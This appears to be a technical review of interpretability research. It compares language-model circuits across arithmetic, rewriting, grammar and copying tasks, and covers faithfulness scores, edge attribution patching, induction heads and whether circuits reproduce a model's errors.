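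Cross-task faithfulness takes importance into account. It is the usual faithfulness score, but for one task's circuit on another task's prompts. Suppose an experimenter tests a grammar circuit on "10+50=", with "27+13=" as the corrupted prompt, and m is the logit of 60 minus the logit of 40. Say the full model has m = 8 on the first prompt and m = −8 on the second, and the grammar circuit alone gives m = −4. Then

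faithfulness = (−4 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 0.25

On this scale, 0.5 corresponds to m = 0, where the model favors neither 60 nor 40. A circuit therefore has to score well above 0.5 to count as doing the sum.

### Calculation, rewriting and grammar

In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues used both measures to test whether language models separate arithmetic from language, as the human brain largely seems to. They studied Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion. There were ten tasks, each with 500 pairs of ordinary and corrupted prompts:

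- calculations such as "2 * 12 + 3", written in digits or in words, and school word problems;
- rewriting an expression from symbols into words or the other way round, without calculating it;
- finding the first operation to carry out in an expression, and the main word of a phrase in a short sentence;
- making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", and naming the category a word belongs to.

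Patching every edge separately would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

edge score = (change in the sender's output) · (average gradient at the receiver's input)

The first factor is the difference between the sending component's outputs on the two prompts. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the receiving component's input affects m, and the researchers averaged it over five points between the two prompts. They kept the 2.5% of edges with the largest scores in absolute value.

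These are some of the cross-task scores for the largest Qwen3 model:

| Circuit found for | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Rewriting in words | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Rewriting in words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

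The two calculation circuits were almost interchangeable, although their prompts used different symbols, and they overlapped more than most pairs of circuits. Neither helped with verb agreement, and the agreement circuit did little for calculation. The other models showed broadly the same split, though less clearly. In Llama-3.1, for example, the circuit for calculating in words scored 0.30 on verb agreement, compared with 1.60 for the agreement circuit.

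Kisako and colleagues found that rewriting an expression uses a different circuit from calculating it. On calculations, the rewriting circuit scores 0.48 and the arithmetic circuit scores 0.60. If the two expressions in a pair are about equally hard, 0.48 means that the model has no preference for the right answer, and 0.60 preserves only about a fifth of the full model's preference. The paper plots its results as percentages of the arithmetic circuit's score, which makes the transfer look substantial because 0.48 becomes 80%. Circuits this small are weak evidence for or against arithmetic sharing components with rewriting.

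The result for rewriting also depends on circuit size. Doubling the circuits to 5% of edges left the broad pattern in the largest Qwen3 model unchanged. The researchers then used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on each task. Arithmetic and language remained separate, but the rewriting circuits transferred less well to other tasks, including calculation, probably because the fixed-size versions included edges that rewriting doesn't need. The change also altered which tasks grouped together, for instance how close rewriting was to word problems.

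One exception to the separation between arithmetic and language is that some circuits for rewriting arithmetic expressions also work for finding the main word of a phrase. In Gemma-2, the circuit for turning words into symbols scored 1.14 on this task, close to the 1.26 of the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.1, both rewriting circuits scored 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the task's own circuit. The scores cover only the first token of each answer, so to rewrite "2 * 12 + 3" the model only has to find the 2 and write "two". Finding the main word also requires picking a word out of the prompt, so the two tasks may share a retrieval mechanism. The study tests nothing closer to copying than this, and none of its tasks involves continuing a repeated pattern, so a separation between arithmetic and grammar provides very little evidence about induction.

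Scoring only the first token also tests only part of the arithmetic. Qwen3 and Gemma-2 write one digit per token, so for the answer 27 their circuits only have to account for the 2, which may require little more than a rough estimate of the answer's size. Kisako and colleagues rescored the circuits of the largest Qwen3 model on complete answers for four tasks. Transfer to calculations in words changed little. Most of the language circuits did worse than before on finding the first operation, where the agreement circuit had scored 0.31 and the task's own circuit 0.57. The researchers did not include calculations in digits in this check.

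### Layers that every task uses

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) made a broader comparison in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its formal tasks concern grammar and the forms and meanings of words, while its functional tasks use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit had to score at least 0.85 on its own task.

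Overlap hardly distinguished formal from functional tasks. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Transfer distinguished them better, although the scores were low. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues consider transfer a valid measure of similarity because it reflects how much each edge matters. Differences in circuit size also limit overlap. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges and the one for recalling an object's colour contained 3.00%, so their overlap would be only about 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

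Every circuit in the study included all the model's MLP layers. When Hanna and colleagues left out the edges that all tasks shared, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. These circuits treat a whole MLP layer as one unit, so two tasks that use different neurons in a layer appear to share it. They also can't be used to tell when two tasks use the same few neurons, as addition and calendar questions do in Llama-3.1.

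*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes each task's circuit instead of keeping only that circuit, across six tasks and five models. When circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When they were made up of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Much of the apparent sharing therefore comes from the size of the components.

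Addition was a partial exception even with the larger units. When the researchers removed only the components that belonged to addition's circuit but not to a second task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Two of the other five tasks involve retrieving information from the prompt, so this is evidence that addition needs some components that retrieval depends on much less.

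### Applying a copying circuit to sums

The experiment by Rai and colleagues comes closest to the question about induction. As described earlier, their circuit for repeated sequences in Llama-3.1 scored 0.55 on sums. Whether that is a lot depends on how other circuits do on the same sums. They also tested circuits for two tasks whose answers are in the prompt. In one, the model has to name the recipient. The prompt mentions Mary and John and stops after "John gave an apple to", so the answer is Mary. In the other, it has to recall which object is in a given box. The table compares integrated gradients with a simpler version of the method that uses a single gradient:

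| Circuit found for | Score on sums, integrated gradients | Score on sums, single gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Repeated sequences | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Recipients | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When the researchers choose edges with integrated gradients, the circuit for repeated sequences has a notably high score. The sequences consisted of first names, so numbers in the prompts can't explain the result. But with a single gradient, its score halves and is barely higher than the recipient circuit's, while the arithmetic circuit's score stays the same. The claim that sums and repeated sequences share a mechanism therefore depends heavily on the method for choosing edges.

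In general, the overlap between two circuits can depend more on the method used to find them than on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares integrated gradients with another method of scoring components. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Rai and colleagues found a circuit from an even mixture of sums and sequences, which gives a rough idea of how many edges the two tasks share. Of its edges, 30% were in both single-task circuits, 25% only in the one for sums, 34% only in the one for sequences and 11% in neither. All three circuits were the same size, so the single-task circuits share at least 30% of their edges. Their overlap, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, is then at least 30/170, or 0.18, compared with about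 0.03 for random circuits of that size.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects what these shared edges can do. In the sums, the original and corrupted prompts differ only in their numbers, so edges outside the circuit still carry the information that the task is to add. The circuit only has to supply the numbers and what is computed from them. In the sequences, the corrupted prompt likewise changes some of the names but keeps the task. Both tests therefore favour edges that carry particular items from earlier in the prompt to the last position. A score of 0.55 may reflect shared edges that move items in this way, and does not necessarily mean that copying heads do any adding. Kisako and colleagues changed the operators as well as the numbers, so their arithmetic circuits may also include components that identify the operation.

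Hanna and colleagues compared arithmetic with a simpler copying task in Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. After two solved examples, the model saw four random tokens and had to repeat the last one. Neither the circuit for this task nor the one for arithmetic overlapped much with the circuit for any other task. But they reported only overlap for this comparison, so each circuit might still support the other task.

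Another test would be to ablate induction heads while a model does sums. Ablating only a few would be a weak test, though, because models can compensate. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five most induction-like heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the improvement that a model gets from seeing a text a second time. In Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, ablating 443 heads removed 97.1% of the improvement, but those are over two-fifths of the model's heads.

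Llama-3.1 may be an easier case. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating more than three induction heads stopped the 8-billion-parameter model from detecting patterns in prompts with ten examples. It also reports that ablating these heads easily breaks the model, so a fall in arithmetic accuracy could reflect general damage. A convincing experiment would compare the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers. It would also leave intact any heads that carry function vectors, because doing so changed the result for few-shot language tasks.

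### Several mechanisms in one task

All these comparisons assume that each task has a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by varying the wording, difficulty or subject matter of prompts for the same task. They found a circuit for each variant and applied it to the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one of those 7 pairs, the model had to name the recipient, and the variants differed only in whether the prompt identified people by name or by letter.

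Arithmetic looked more uniform. Three of its five pairs transferred both ways and two transferred one way. The failures might be small, because any loss larger than the measurement noise counted as a failure, and for sums that noise was only 1 to 3 percentage points. All nine pairs of sequence variants transferred both ways.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the edges they use instead of deciding in advance which prompts belong together. They compute edge scores for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. In GPT-2, this method divided a mixture of recipient and sequence prompts into seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. Within a single task, the clusters were informative mainly when transfer failed both ways. In other cases, they often revealed no more structure than random groups did.

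Applying this method to a mixture of sums and arrow prompts might show whether the model treats them as one task. However, prompts that look different could fall into separate clusters even if the same neurons add the numbers, so researchers would still need to test each cluster's circuit on the other cluster's prompts.

### Does a circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit can score well on average and still fail to explain the cases where the model goes wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues examined this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), mainly with the recipient task in GPT-2 small. They compared one circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand with three found by automated methods. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but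 on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. With only two names to choose from, it gave the right answer in the other 84.8%. Errors occur on less than 1% of the prompts, so they barely affect an average over all prompts. They also tend to be close calls, where a small change can flip the answer, but Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit still reproduced errors less often than equally close correct answers.

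They then looked for attention heads that the hand-built circuit had left out. Adding heads at selected positions, according to 63 rules, raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Some of the added heads carried information about the object, such as "bone" in "Courtney gave a bone to". The object shouldn't affect who receives it, but when the researchers replaced that information with the corresponding information for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

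Models make too few mistakes on easy arithmetic problems for their errors to be studied well. Zhang and colleagues included subtraction in Llama-3.1, which got 56 of 1,000 test problems wrong, but left out addition because the model made only seven errors. Having so few errors also makes it harder to test whether tasks share components, because matching errors on two tasks would be strong evidence that the same components do both. Sums of several long numbers would produce many more mistakes, because their carries are often borderline. Researchers could then check whether a circuit found for ordinary sums gets the same carries wrong as the model does, both in these longer sums and in add-k prompts with equally long numbers.
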